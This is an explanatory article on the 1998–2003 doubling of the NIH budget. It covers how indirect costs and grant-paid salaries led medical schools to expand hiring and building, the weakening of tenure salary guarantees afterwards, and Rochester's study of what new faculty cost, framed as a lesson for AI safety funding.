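# University hiring and laboratory building during the 1998–2003 NIH budget doubling, and its lessons for AI safety funding

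## The NIH budget doubling and how universities are paid for research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the United States government's main funder of medical research. Between fiscal years 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled its budget from about $13.6 billion to about $27.1 billion. Medical schools and universities hired scientists and built laboratories because they expected further growth. After 2003, Congress held the budget nearly level, but these institutions still had to pay the salaries and building loans. Groups that study AI safety now face a similar decision about how many people to hire and how much to build on grants that may stop.

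### The budget from 1998 to 2026

NIH's budget grew by about 9% a year on average between 1970 and 1998, and by close to 15% a year during the doubling, according to *The writing on the wall*, a critique of American research funding. The table gives selected years from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). A federal fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2003 began in October 2002. The totals include some transfers and special funds, so the series starts slightly above the usually cited $13.6 billion.

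| Fiscal year | Budget ($ billion) | Change on previous year | In 2024 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | +7.3% | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | +14.3% | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | +14.1% | 36.5 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | +14.7% | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | +14.0% | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | +16.5% | 50.2 |
| 2004 | 28.0 | +3.2% | 50.0 |
| 2005 | 28.6 | +2.0% | 49.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | +2.2% | 46.1 |
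| 2009 | 30.5 | +3.2% | 44.8 |
| 2013 | 29.3 | −5.0% | 39.3 |
| 2015 | 30.3 | +0.6% | 39.0 |
| 2016 | 32.3 | +6.6% | 40.7 |
| 2018 | 37.3 | +8.8% | 44.7 |
| 2023 | 47.7 | +5.5% | 49.4 |
| 2024 | 47.3 | −0.8% | 47.3 |
| 2025 | 47.0 | −0.6% | 45.8 |
| 2026 | 47.5 | +1.0% | 45.1 |

The last column adjusts for inflation with the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles for NIH. The index tracks the prices of what laboratories buy, including staff time, supplies and equipment, and has historically risen faster than prices in the overall economy. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen used it in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008) to put the real increase between 1998 and 2003 at 66%. The newer figures in the table give an increase of 68%.

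After 2003, small budget increases did not keep up with research prices, and in 2006 the budget fell outright, by 0.1%, its first decline since 1970. By 2007 NIH had lost about a fifth of the buying power it had gained since 1998, and by 2015, the low point, a little over half. The table therefore does not support Freeman and Van Reenen's claim that the fall in real spending had largely undone the doubling. Even in 2015 the budget bought about 30% more research than in 1998, so a return to the old level of funding cannot explain the distress of those years. By then many more scientists were competing for the money.

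The economic stimulus law of 2009 interrupted the slow decline by giving NIH more than $10 billion on top of its regular budget, a one-time addition of about a third (not included in the table). In March 2013 the sequester, a set of automatic cuts across federal spending, cut NIH's budget by $1.55 billion. From 2016 the budget again grew faster than inflation, until 2023, when its buying power came within 2% of its 2003 peak.

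Since then the budget has been flat again. For 2026 President Trump asked Congress to cut it by about 40%, to $27.9 billion, which is close to what NIH received in 2004, before adjusting for inflation. Congress instead provided $47.5 billion, which the Congressional Research Service estimates is 10.3% below the 2003 peak in real terms. The budget for fiscal 2027 is unsettled. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a $100 million increase, according to the advocacy organisation ACT for NIH (2026). The Senate committee's bills keep most civilian research accounts near their 2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December.

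### How a grant pays a university

NIH spends only about a tenth of its budget on its own laboratories, which are mostly on its campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Most of the rest goes to other institutions. Elias Zerhouni, then the director of NIH, put that share at 83%, spread over more than 3,000 institutions (Zerhouni (2006), *NIH in the Post Doubling Era*), and it was still nearly 82% in 2023. Michael Stephens, a former staff member of the House subcommittee that writes the NIH budget, told a 1999 Congressional Research Service seminar for congressional staff that the bulk of the outside money went to about 30 large institutions such as Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Yale (summarised in Iglehart and Smith (2000), *Medical Research Funding*). About half of the outside money goes to medical schools, so when Congress doubled the NIH budget, a large part of the increase became research income for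 them.

Most of this income comes from grants for single projects. The standard grant is the R01, which supports a scientist and a team of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers working on a topic the scientist chooses. Most academic bioscientists get their own laboratory through an R01, and universities often treat its renewal as an unwritten condition of tenure.

A scientist, whom NIH calls the principal investigator, writes a proposal. A panel of outside experts scores it against others in the same field, and an advisory council at the relevant NIH institute gives it a second review. The institute then funds proposals from the top of the ranking down to a cut-off, called the payline, which depends on the money available and the number of proposals. The success rate is the share of reviewed proposals funded in a fiscal year. NIH counts a proposal only once even if the applicant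 revises and resubmits it that year. The funding rate counts people instead of proposals and is usually higher, because some people apply more than once. By Zerhouni's figures, the success rate in 2006 was about 20% and the funding rate about 25%.

NIH awards the grant to the university, on the scientist's behalf. Suppose the project needs $300,000 in a year for salaries, supplies and a $50,000 microscope. These are the direct costs, the part of a grant spent on the project itself. The laboratory also uses a building, electricity and an accounts office, which it shares with many others. The university receives indirect costs, officially "facilities and administrative costs", for these shared resources. It negotiates an indirect cost rate with the government in advance, and NIH applies that rate to the eligible part of the direct costs, which excludes large equipment. At a rate of 50%, NIH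 pays another $125,000 on the $250,000 left after the microscope, so the university receives $425,000 in all.

In February 2025 NIH announced a 15% cap on the indirect cost rate, which would reduce the indirect payment in this example from $125,000 to $37,500. A federal court blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026. Congress then kept a clause in the 2026 budget law that bars the government from changing how it sets the rates.

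The salaries in the grant are soft money, income that lasts only as long as a grant or contract. Hard money is income the university can count on without winning grants, such as tuition, state appropriations and the yearly payout from its endowment. A professor's salary often mixes the two. If the grant in the example pays 70% of the investigator's salary, the medical school pays the other 30%, and when the grant ends, the school must pay the whole salary or a new grant must be found. Medical schools also employ research-only faculty, usually off the tenure track, and expect them to raise most or all of their pay from grants. A school can appoint them with little hard money as long as the grants continue. *The writing on the wall* describes a loop in which competition between institutions led them to hire more investigators, build more laboratories and rely on NIH money for more of their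 salaries, which in turn increased the competition.

A grant typically runs for four or five years, and NIH has traditionally paid it in yearly instalments from each year's budget. Every new award therefore commits money that Congress has not yet voted. In 2006 such commitments took up over 80% of the NIH budget, according to Zerhouni. NIH had to fund new grants from the money freed by ending projects, plus any increase from Congress. In 2025 it partly moved away from instalments and began to reserve half of the money available for new and renewed project grants for awards that it pays in full at the start. The number of new and renewed project grants fell from 10,086 in 2024 to 6,095 in 2025, on almost the same total budget.

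### What Congress promised, and who warned

In 1995, with a new Republican majority in Congress pledging deep spending cuts, NIH director Harold Varmus gave a lecture titled "Biomedical Research Enters the Steady State". The campaign to double the NIH budget was under way by January 1997, when Senator Connie Mack of Florida introduced a resolution that NIH appropriations "should be increased by 100 percent over the next 5 fiscal years" (Congressional Record, 1997). That May the Senate voted 98–0 for an amendment by Mack with the same aim (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00078*).

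The vote was not binding, and Congress had to approve the money each year. "You can't spend resolutions," Al Teich of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said in *NIH Research Funding Reality Fails To Keep Pace With Rhetoric* (Smaglik). The Clinton administration favoured a slower timetable, closer to a decade. *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum* (Hollon) reported that the administration asked for an increase of about $1 billion for 2001 and Congress approved $2.5 billion. The last increase passed early in 2003 under George W. Bush, who had supported the doubling in his election campaign, and one advocate said that supporters could "all declare victory" (Agres, *Final 2003 funding*).

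These commitments stopped at 2003. Mack's resolution covered five fiscal years, and a later chart from the House Budget Committee, *GOP Delivers on Promise*, describes the 2003 money as the "final installment". Advocates did look further ahead. The *FY 2002 Proposal* from the Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research Funding, a coalition that lobbied for NIH, called it essential to "sustain the momentum" after the doubling and pointed out that each year's grants created commitments for later years. It did not propose an amount for those years, but said the research community would develop "responsible funding principles for the post-doubling years" during 2001, when Congress had already passed three of the five increases.

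Early doubts were mostly about whether NIH could spend the money well. At the 1999 seminar, the columnist Daniel Greenberg said, "I don't think they can handle the money they have now." Stephens, on the same panel, calculated that after paying for more and larger grants, training, buildings and inflation, the doubling would still leave $5.4 billion for new initiatives. He suggested, among other things, helping to build another 25 to 30 very large research centres. Iglehart and Smith record no discussion of how anyone would pay for these centres once the growth ended.

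By the middle of the doubling, there were already warnings about what would happen when it ended. In June 2001, *NIH Prays for a Soft Landing After Its Doubling Ride Ends*, in the journal Science, reported that the number of grants might stall in 2002 because most of the budget was already committed to existing projects. Two increases of 14% or more were still to come. The National Cancer Institute, the largest part of NIH, expected to need 8% more in 2004 just to meet earlier commitments, according to CancerNetwork. The Bush administration proposed a 2% increase for NIH as a whole. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represents research scientists, had asked for 10%, and a lobbyist for biochemists told Agres, in *Funding 2004*, that several years at 2% would leave the effect of the doubling "pretty much dissipated".

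Whether universities should have seen this coming is disputed. Martin Apple, president of the Council of Scientific Society Presidents, told Russo in 2003, "This has been forecast from day one, five years ago" (*The NIH*). *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, a later study of postdoctoral researchers, calls the doubling a surprise. The two accounts are compatible, since the study is about the size and speed of the increase and Apple was talking about its end. A university planning a laboratory in 2000 knew the year in which the large increases would stop, but not what would follow. Even in the last months of the doubling, informed people were asking for increases of anywhere from 2% to 10%. Zerhouni defended the institutions by saying that they had answered calls from Congress and successive administrations for more research. Congress and the administrations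 did make those calls, but without promising to pay for the new capacity after 2003.

Political support for increasing NIH's budget had also weakened. The Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*, a 2006 commentary, lists several causes: resentment in physics and other fields that had gone without similar increases, a scandal over undisclosed drug-company fees to NIH scientists, and the loss of NIH's most energetic champions on the key committees. War and security spending also competed for attention and money. President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, described a general feeling that it would take some time "for the snake to digest the pig". The commentary predicted that another doubling commitment would reach the congressional agenda within a couple of years. Apart from the one-time stimulus, NIH did not receive another increase of more than 4% until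 2016.

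## Faculty hired on grant salaries

A medical school that wanted to grow during the doubling could hire scientists and pay their salaries from NIH grants. The school received more money this way than if it paid the salaries itself, and it had fewer obligations if the grants ended. Universities had been charging salaries to grants since the 1950s, and the doubling expanded the practice.

### What a school gained

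Suppose a scientist earns $100,000 a year and works full time on an NIH project, at a school with a typical indirect cost rate of 55%. Johnston, Desmond-Hellmann and colleagues (2015), in *Predictors of Negotiated NIH Indirect Rates at US Institutions*, collected rates from 72 of the 100 institutions with the most NIH funding. Between 2006 and 2010 the rates averaged 54.5% and ranged from 36.3% to 78%.

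If the school charges the salary to the grant, NIH pays the $100,000 and adds 55% for indirect costs. If the school pays the salary from its own funds, NIH adds nothing, because it calculates indirect costs only on what the grant pays for.

| | Salary charged to the grant | Salary paid by the school |
|---|---|---|
| NIH pays the school | $155,000 | $0 |
| The school pays the scientist | $100,000 | $100,000 |
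| Balance before overhead | +$55,000 | −$100,000 |

The school is $155,000 a year better off if it charges the salary to the grant. It gains more by also charging fringe benefits, such as health insurance and pension contributions. *Sustaining Discovery* (2015), from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), gives the example of a researcher who earns $120,000 and spends half the working year on a grant. The grant pays $60,000 in salary and $26,460 in benefits, and indirect costs at 55% add $47,553, so the school receives $134,013. At the same rates, a $100,000 salary charged in full would bring in about $223,000.

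Universities answer that the indirect payment only repays their shared costs, and often repays too little. In 2000, after Congress asked for an investigation, the research institute RAND Corporation estimated in *Paying for Research Facilities and Administration* that the government paid 70% to 90% of the indirect costs due under the negotiated rates, leaving universities $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion short. On the $100,000 salary, the university would receive $38,500 to $49,500 instead of $55,000. In its *Report of the Working Group on The Cost of Doing Business*, COGR, an association of research universities, attributed about $1 billion of the 2000 shortfall to agencies that paid only 75% to 80% of the full rate, and another $200 million to a federal limit on administrative costs. RAND also found that overhead made up a smaller share of research costs at universities (31%) than at federal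 laboratories (33%) or industrial ones (36%). According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), a January 2026 paper by the firm Attain Partners concluded that RAND's findings still hold.

The universities' answer shows that a school may make no profit on research, but the case for charging the salary to a grant is just as strong, because the school has to heat and light the laboratory whoever pays the scientist. Suppose the overhead for this scientist really costs $65,000. The school loses $10,000 a year with the salary on the grant and $165,000 if it pays the salary itself, so the grant still saves it $155,000.

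The same figures show why expansion looked cheap. Apart from the start-up package, another scientist would cost this school $10,000 a year for as long as the grants lasted. Joel Norris, a professor at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, argues in *The Crisis in Extramural Funding*, an article for the American Association of University Professors, that paying salaries from grants removed a natural limit on the demand for them. When professors wanted only summer pay and money for a few students and technicians, the number of professorships limited how much they could ask for, but no such limit applies to the number of investigators whose whole salary comes from outside funding.

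Norris also believes that outside research usually loses money for a university, and explains why universities pursue it anyway. Federal agencies treat indirect payments as compensation for past spending and do not restrict their use, so administrators can use them to fill a gap in this year's budget. Researchers and departments have little reason to turn down an unprofitable grant, because the money they get back from the university does not depend on what the grant costs the university. Grants also bring prestige, which helps a university charge higher tuition.

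Grant salaries also moved risk from the school to the scientist, because a school that had promised nothing beyond the grant could have no further obligation once the grant ended.

Since 1990, Congress has limited these charges with a salary cap, the highest yearly rate of pay that a school can charge to an NIH grant. The cap applies to the rate of pay, not the total dollars charged, according to Brown University's guidance for its staff. In 2012, the cap was $179,700. If a physician earned $300,000 and spent half of the year on an NIH project, the school could charge half of $179,700, or $89,850. The school had to cover the remaining $60,150 of the half-year's salary itself. The cap does not restrict what the institution pays the person, according to an NIH notice.

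The cap rose from $120,000 in 1990 to $136,000 in 1999, and it reached $199,700 in 2011 before Congress lowered it for the first time. The cap makes highly paid physicians more expensive for a school to put on grants, but it does not affect the scientist in the example, whose $100,000 salary has been below the cap since 1990.

### Grant salaries since the 1950s

In its early years, NIH wanted its grants "to add rather than replace support from the parent institution", according to *The Endless Frontier*, a history of federal research funding by the economist Paula Stephan (2013). But it began to pay part of a professor's salary if the university asked, and some scientists preferred its grants for this reason. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in all fields, paid two months of summer salary and considered the rest of the year the university's responsibility.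 Its first director, Alan Waterman, feared that universities would press professors to cover their own salaries with grants. But the Army and the Air Force would pay up to 100% of a salary, and in 1960 NSF gave in to college administrators and let them charge academic-year salaries to its grants.

In the same year the President's Science Advisory Committee, in a report named after the chemist Glenn Seaborg, asked the government to support the salaries of newly hired faculty so that universities could make long-term commitments. Many scientists opposed federal money for senior salaries. The committee disagreed, but shared one of their worries, that a professor might become "partly or wholly responsible for raising his own salary". It warned that universities would create a "second-class citizenry" if they made permanent appointments that relied on particular federal projects and refused to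 pay the salaries if the federal money ran out.

Federal agencies refused to give universities long-term money for salaries, but they increasingly used individual grants to pay for the time professors spent on each project. This arrangement was close to the one the committee had warned about. By 1968–69, almost half of the country's medical school faculty received some of their salary from the federal government.

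In 1960 the biologist George Beadle, a member of the committee and a dean at the California Institute of Technology, considered what would happen if the federal government suddenly cut off or drastically reduced its support. "This will not and cannot happen short of a complete economic collapse", he wrote. The government did not withdraw, but universities were soon in difficulty anyway. In constant 2008 dollars, federal spending on university research nearly quadrupled between 1958 and 1968. It then fell by 6% over four years, and in 1978 it was only 5% higher than in 1968. Universities had therefore seen rapid federal growth give way to a level budget a generation before the NIH doubling ended.

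### What the doubling added

Medical schools had been moving away from tenured and tenure-track appointments for years before the doubling began. In their basic science departments, such as biochemistry and physiology, 68% of the faculty hired in 1985 had tenure or were on the tenure track. By 2004 this had fallen to 51%, according to Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) figures reported by FASEB. Among all faculty in these departments, the share fell from 83% to 76%.

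These figures cover 19 years, and the doubling took up only five of them, so the whole change should not be attributed to it. If the decline among new hires was steady, it was about 0.9 percentage points a year, which would put four or five of the 17 points in the doubling years. The decline may have been faster or slower in those years, but we can't tell from figures for only the first and last years.

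A yearly survey by the heads of physiology departments shows a similar pattern in salaries. The average share of pay that physiology faculty drew from research grants rose by 15 percentage points between 1989 and 2003. If the rise was steady, about five of those points came during the doubling. After 2003 the share stopped rising. The survey includes people who mainly teach, so it understates how much researchers relied on grants, but this affects the trend less than the level. The timing suggests that schools could move more of their payroll onto grants only while grant money was growing.

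NSF's Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which follows people with American doctorates through their careers, covers a longer period. It counted 19,400 biomedical scientists in tenured academic posts in 1993 and 24,300 in 2012, an increase of 25%. Tenure-track posts, whose holders do not yet have tenure, grew by 30%. Over the same years, the number of doctorates universities awarded in biology and medicine rose by 70%, and the number of postdoctoral researchers by 72%. FASEB attributes part of the gap to growth in faculty posts outside the tenure track. These posts include research-only faculty and people hired mainly to teach or treat patients, so their growth is an imperfect measure of how many scientists had to raise their own pay.

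Schools could also become more dependent on grants without hiring anyone, because a professor who won a second grant could charge more of their salary to NIH. According to Stephan, most of the new grants during the doubling went to established researchers. The share of investigators who held more than one R01, NIH's standard grant, rose from 22% to 29%, while the number of first-time investigators grew by less than 10%.

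The typical grant rose from $247,000 a year in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009, but most of that increase was inflation. Research prices rose by about 49% over those years, according to the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, so the typical grant grew by only about 5% in real terms. Stephan also attributes part of the nominal increase to faculty in soft-money posts who charged more of their pay to grants. If professors did take much more salary out of each grant, they must have had less left for staff, supplies and equipment.

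### Tenure without a salary

Tenure usually protects a professor's job and income as well as academic freedom, but in medical schools it increasingly protected only the job title. AAMC surveys medical schools on their employment policies every three years, and all 126 accredited schools answered in 2008. AAMC's *The Relationship between Tenure and Guaranteed Salary for U.S. Medical School Faculty* (2010) gives the share of schools where tenure came with no financial guarantee. The table's percentages are shares of the schools that offered tenure, and its column on full salaries comes from FASEB. Clinical departments are those whose faculty treat patients, such as surgery.

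| Year | Basic science: no guarantee | Basic science: full salary guaranteed | Clinical: no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 24% | 39% | 29% |
| 2002 | 31% | 21% | 36% |
| 2005 | 35% | 7% | 38% |
| 2008 | 38% | 6% | 41% |

The number of schools offering the full guarantee in basic science departments fell from 46 in 1999 to eight in 2005. (FASEB's text gives the 1999 figure as 46%, but its table shows 46 schools out of 119.) Many schools replaced it with a partial guarantee, such as a base salary or a fixed amount, and the number offering one rose from 28 to 54. At these schools, a tenured biochemist who lost a grant could stay on at lower pay.

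The share of schools with no salary guarantee rose fastest between 1999 and 2002, midway through the doubling, and kept rising after the budget levelled off. The data begin after the doubling had started, so they do not show whether the change was slower before. After 2003, the share of physiologists' pay that came from grants stopped growing, but schools kept withdrawing the promise to pay them if their grants ended.

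Drexel University's medical school offered some faculty "tenure of title", an honour held "without any right to, interest in, or expectation of any compensation". In 2008 another 15 schools were considering whether to revise or clarify what their tenure guaranteed.

AAMC attributes the trend to the schools' finances. Hard money made up only 14.7% of medical school revenue in 2008 (17.7% at public schools and 10.9% at private ones), so a school that guaranteed the full salary of every tenured scientist would have been taking a considerable risk. AAMC presents the weaker guarantees as a way to manage this risk. They reduced the risk to the school, but professors were still just as likely to lose a grant and now had less protection if they did.

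### How much of their pay faculty raised

Stephan writes that medical school faculty, even those with tenure, "routinely cover close to 100 percent" of their salaries from grants, but gives no figures for this. AAMC's *Sponsored Program Salary Support to Medical School Faculty in 2009* (2011) found much lower averages. It counted salary from all grants and contracts, federal or not.

| Average share of salary from grants and contracts, fiscal 2009 | All | With an MD | Without an MD |
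|---|---|---|---|
| All full-time faculty | 15.4% | 12% | 32% |
| Faculty with any grant-paid salary | 36% | 29% | 49% |

The first row includes physicians who do no research, so it is a poor guide to scientists. The second row covers what AAMC calls "research faculty," meaning anyone who received at least one dollar of salary from a grant or contract during the year. This group is much wider than research-only faculty, since it includes a surgeon who spends one day a week on a clinical trial. Research faculty made up 47.6% of full-time faculty at the schools that responded. The figure was also almost half in 1968–69, counting only federal money, so the share of faculty with some outside salary had probably changed little in 40 years.

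AAMC calculated each school's percentage by dividing total salary paid from grants by total salary, and then averaged the schools' percentages. High earners therefore count for more in a school's percentage. AAMC's *Supplemental Information for Sponsored Programs Salary Support to Medical School Faculty* (2011) defines salary to include what physicians earn from treating patients. A school might employ only a biochemist who earns $100,000, all of it from grants, and a cardiologist who earns $300,000, including $60,000 from grants. The school's percentage would be 40%, although the biochemist draws 100% of their pay from grants and the cardiologist draws 20%.

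The 49% for researchers without an MD is the most useful figure, because few of them earn money from patients. But it is an average, and it could mean that every scientist raised half of their pay, or that half of them raised nearly all of it and the others almost none. The AAMC says the share varies widely within institutions.

The 49% figure is somewhat uncertain because only 74 schools, or 56%, completed the survey, and the figure comes from 47 of them. The missing schools could have depended on grants more or less heavily. AAMC considers its sample representative by region, ownership and research intensity, and according to FASEB, a 2011 NIH analysis also found an average of about 50% among faculty with PhDs. The typical medical school scientist is therefore unlikely to have raised close to 100% of their salary from grants. Stephan's description fits a narrower group, whose posts came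 with no salary from the school.

Some schools set explicit targets. In 2013 the University of Pittsburgh's medical school announced that it aimed to cover an average of 75% of faculty salaries from research grants. Faculty who missed their individual targets could lose up to 20% of their salary the following year.

Krugman and Bayingana (2025), in *Soft money, hard power*, describe how such posts work now. In 2023 they interviewed 30 faculty members in global health at a large American school of public health, where soft money is even more common than in medical schools. The school paid tenure-track professors about 20% of their salary for teaching and committee work, and the professors raised the rest from grants. Faculty outside the tenure track generally had to raise all of it. A few professors had their whole salary paid from endowment gifts. The university's indirect cost rate was 63%,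 so a $100,000 salary on an NIH grant brought the university $163,000.

Most of the faculty worked on several projects at once to make up a full salary. One person outside the tenure track explained that with only one project, they would have no pay the next month if its funding suddenly ended, but also found it hard to commit fully to any of the projects. Many senior researchers said they spent more time managing grants than doing research. A tenured professor compared the faculty to "hunters with a license", but thought the pressure made their ideas sharper. These are the views of 30 people at one school, and the study was originally about efforts to reform global health. They still show how widely individuals can vary around an average of 49%, since colleagues at the same school could depend on grants for none, most or all of their pay.

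### Proposals to limit grant salaries

By 2010 the heads of American science were openly questioning the use of grants to pay faculty salaries. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said he understood why a college administrator would like "getting a faculty salary paid for free", but wanted more of the money to go to research in the long term (Fierce Biotech's *Research grants harder to win*). In October, NIH's (2011) options for managing scarce funds included limiting investigators' salaries, making smaller awards, giving each investigator fewer grants, and leaving the system to correct itself.

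In *The writing on the wall* (2013), Henry Bourne, a pharmacologist at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed capping the share of an investigator's salary that could come from research project grants. The cap would start at 90% and fall by ten percentage points every five years, reaching 50% after 20 years. Bourne argued that grant-funded salaries make scientists less willing to teach, weaken the loyalty between them and their institutions, and discourage them from trying new ideas. *Two funding proposals*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, also suggests a cap of about 50%, to free money for more grants.

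Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, also asked the government to revise the indirect payment on salaries and the rule that lets grants cover 100% of a salary, gradually over about ten years. One of the four, Harold Varmus, had been director of NIH when the doubling began. They called the indirect payment a perverse incentive because it encouraged universities to add faculty without investing enough of their own money in them. They also described the number of faculty with institutional support as stagnant, though the Survey of Doctorate Recipients suggests that tenured posts grew slowly, at a little over 1% a year.

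The AAMC had already objected to a limit in 2011. It argued that medical schools relied on grants for salaries far less than critics claimed, and that a limit "could have a devastating effect on the research enterprise". It said the most productive scientists would suffer first because they win the most grants.

AAMC's two arguments are in some tension. If scientists draw only a third or a half of their pay from grants, a 50% limit would affect few of them. The limit could do serious damage only if many scientists drew far more than the average, as the critics believed. AAMC's averages cannot show how many did.

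The cost of a limit per scientist is easier to work out. Take a scientist who earns $100,000 and raises 90% of it from grants, at a school with an indirect cost rate of 55%. Under a 50% limit, the school would have to find another $40,000 for the salary and would lose $22,000 in indirect payments. For 100 such scientists, this comes to $6.2 million a year. On Bourne's timetable, the school would take on this cost in four steps of $1.55 million, five years apart. NIH's budget would stay the same, so it could spend the $6.2 million on other research.

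Finding the money would be hard for schools with little secure income. In 2000, RAND considered a similar problem, how universities would respond if the government paid less of their indirect costs. It had no data on this, but suggested they might build fewer laboratories, or spend less on their own research, teaching or patient care. Bourne, in *A recipe for mediocrity and disaster, in five axioms*, hoped donors would help, and urged scientists to tell donors that universities now needed money for professors more than for buildings. A school that found no other source would have to employ fewer scientists.

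## What each new researcher cost the medical school

In the example of a scientist whose $100,000 salary came from a grant, the school lost only $10,000 a year, but the example leaves out the costs before the grant arrives. Until then, the school has to pay the scientist's salary, run the laboratory and provide a start-up package, which is the money, equipment and staff an institution gives a newly hired researcher until grants come in. Even after grants arrive, they do not cover everything.

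### Start-up packages, salaries and space

No systematic figures on start-up packages existed in 2002, so Ehrenberg, Rizzo and Jakubson surveyed department chairs at more than 200 research universities for *Who Bears the Growing Cost of Science at Universities?* (2003) and received 572 replies. A package could include laboratory renovation, equipment, pay for technicians and postdoctoral researchers, summer salary and a lighter teaching load. The table gives their results for biology. "Research I" was the Carnegie Foundation's category for universities with the most outside research funding, and "highest" is the average of the most expensive packages that chairs reported.

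| Biology departments | Assistant professor: average | Assistant professor: highest | Senior professor: average | Senior professor: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, Research I | $403,000 | $438,000 | $957,000 | $1,575,000 |
| Public, Research I | $308,000 | $430,000 | $651,000 | $856,000 |
| Private, other | $200,000 | $209,000 | $481,000 | $556,000 |
| Public, other | $173,000 | $217,000 | $438,000 | $709,000 |

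Some of these averages come from very few departments (seven, for senior professors at private Research I universities). The survey covered science departments across whole universities, so it is only a rough guide to medical school costs.

Universities can rarely recover start-up money through indirect costs. Ehrenberg and colleagues explain that a new scientist usually arrives without a grant to charge. Senior scientists may bring grants, but federal limits on several categories of overhead often prevent the university from recovering the cost of their start-up packages too.

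The school pays a new researcher's whole salary until the first grant, and usually part of it afterwards. At Case Western Reserve University (2026), grants cover about 48% of medical faculty salaries, and the school wants to raise that share to 70%. Its median assistant professor in basic science earns about $126,000 a year. If grants cover 48% of that, the school pays about $65,000 a year, and at 70% it would pay about $38,000.

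The NIH salary cap adds little to the cost of a typical laboratory scientist. The cap is $228,000 in 2026, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's *School of Medicine (SOM) Proposal Budgeting Tools & Standards*. The median full professor of basic science at an American medical school earns slightly less, about $224,000.

Each recruit also needed space. In 2000 the University of Rochester's medical centre was planning a 143,000-square-foot building for 35 new faculty and their staff. The project would cost $36 million, according to *Economic Impact of URMC Strategic Plan* (Gardner 2000), a forecast the medical centre commissioned. That is just over $1 million per new faculty member, although 25,000 square feet of the building was for later growth. Schools often borrowed to pay for such buildings.

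A school recovers the cost of space and other overhead only gradually, through indirect-cost payments that vary by funder. AAMC's *Academic Medicine Investment in Medical Research* (2015) found that in 2013 NIH paid medical schools an average of 46 cents in indirect costs for each eligible dollar of direct costs. Companies paid 31 cents, and foundations and other non-profit funders paid 9 cents.

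### The Rochester study

Rochester's medical centre wanted to regain its place among the top fifteen academic medical centres for research. Its share of NIH funding had fallen between 1988 and 1999. It planned to hire 50 faculty and then another 35, and to spend about $149 million on facilities. By October 2000 it had filled nearly all of the first 50 posts, and its NIH funding was growing three times as fast as the year before.

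The neurologist Ray Dorsey and colleagues, including the medical school's dean, David Guzick, later calculated what some of this hiring had cost. Their 2009 paper, *The Economics of New Faculty Hires in Basic Science*, compared what the school spent on 25 basic scientists it hired between 1999 and 2004 with the grants they won through 2006. Sixteen were assistant professors and nine were full professors, according to Inside Higher Ed.

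The school spent the most at the start and received the grants later, so adding up the dollars would make the hires look cheaper than they were. The study therefore converted every amount to its present value in 2006, using the school's approximate cost of capital, which is the yearly rate it pays to borrow money or forgoes by not investing it. At a rate of *r*, an amount spent or received *n* years before 2006 is multiplied by (1 + *r*)ⁿ. For example, at an illustrative rate of 5%, $1 million spent on a laboratory in 1999 counts as $1.41 million, and a $1 million grant in 2005 counts as $1.05 million.

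*A strategy for allocating central funds to support new faculty recruitment* (2005) had already proposed choosing between candidates this way. It treats each recruit as a project and compares the present value of the income the school expects with the present value of what it will spend.

The Rochester study counted start-up costs and indirect costs as the school's investment:

| Rochester's 25 recruits, 1999–2006 | $ million, present value in 2006 |
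|---|---|
| Start-up costs | 33.1 |
| Indirect costs | 35.9 |
| **Total investment** | **69.0** |
| Indirect payments from grants | 29.1 |
| **Gap** | **39.9** |

The scientists won $99.7 million in grants, or $1.45 for every dollar the school invested. Of that, $70.7 million covered the direct costs of their projects. Only the indirect payments, which came to 42 cents per dollar invested, could offset the school's investment. This left the school about $1.6 million short per scientist, and it had to add 40 cents of its own to every grant dollar.

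Start-up costs made up 83% of the gap. The other $6.8 million was overhead the grants did not cover, about seven cents per grant dollar. If the same scientists had won another $99.7 million on the same terms, without new start-up money, the total gap would have grown to $46.7 million, but the gap per grant dollar would have fallen to 23 cents. Indirect payments alone would never have repaid the start-up costs, because they did not cover the overhead. The real loss may have been smaller if some of that overhead was for buildings and offices the school would have run anyway.

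Rochester's start-up costs averaged $1.3 million per scientist. The same mix of junior and senior biologists would have cost about $600,000 each at the 2002 survey's averages for private Research I universities. The present-value adjustment explains part of the difference, and medical school laboratories may also cost more to set up.

These hires were otherwise successful, and 24 of the 25 were still at the school in 2006. The senior recruits won more grant money per dollar invested than the junior ones. Guzick told Inside Higher Ed that schools knew research was expensive, but "nobody, I think, really understood quite how expensive this is".

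Rochester covered the gap from its endowment and fundraising, which Guzick considered the university's most vulnerable sources of money in the financial crisis. In *Faculty Senate Remarks* (2009), the university's president, Seligman, reported that the endowment had lost about 18% of its value in six months and that cash gifts were down 38% on the year before. The medical centre was trying to cut expenses by about $30 million, partly because the medical school had a structural deficit. Seligman did not attribute the deficit to research hiring, and he also expected cuts in government payments for patient care.

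### If a grant comes late or a renewal fails

Many of the Rochester scientists applied for their first grants while NIH's budget was still growing quickly. With less grant money, the gap would have been wider. Suppose each scientist had five years in the study and lost a fifth of their grant money to a one-year delay. If the school's costs stayed the same, the gap would rise to $45.7 million, or 57 cents per grant dollar.

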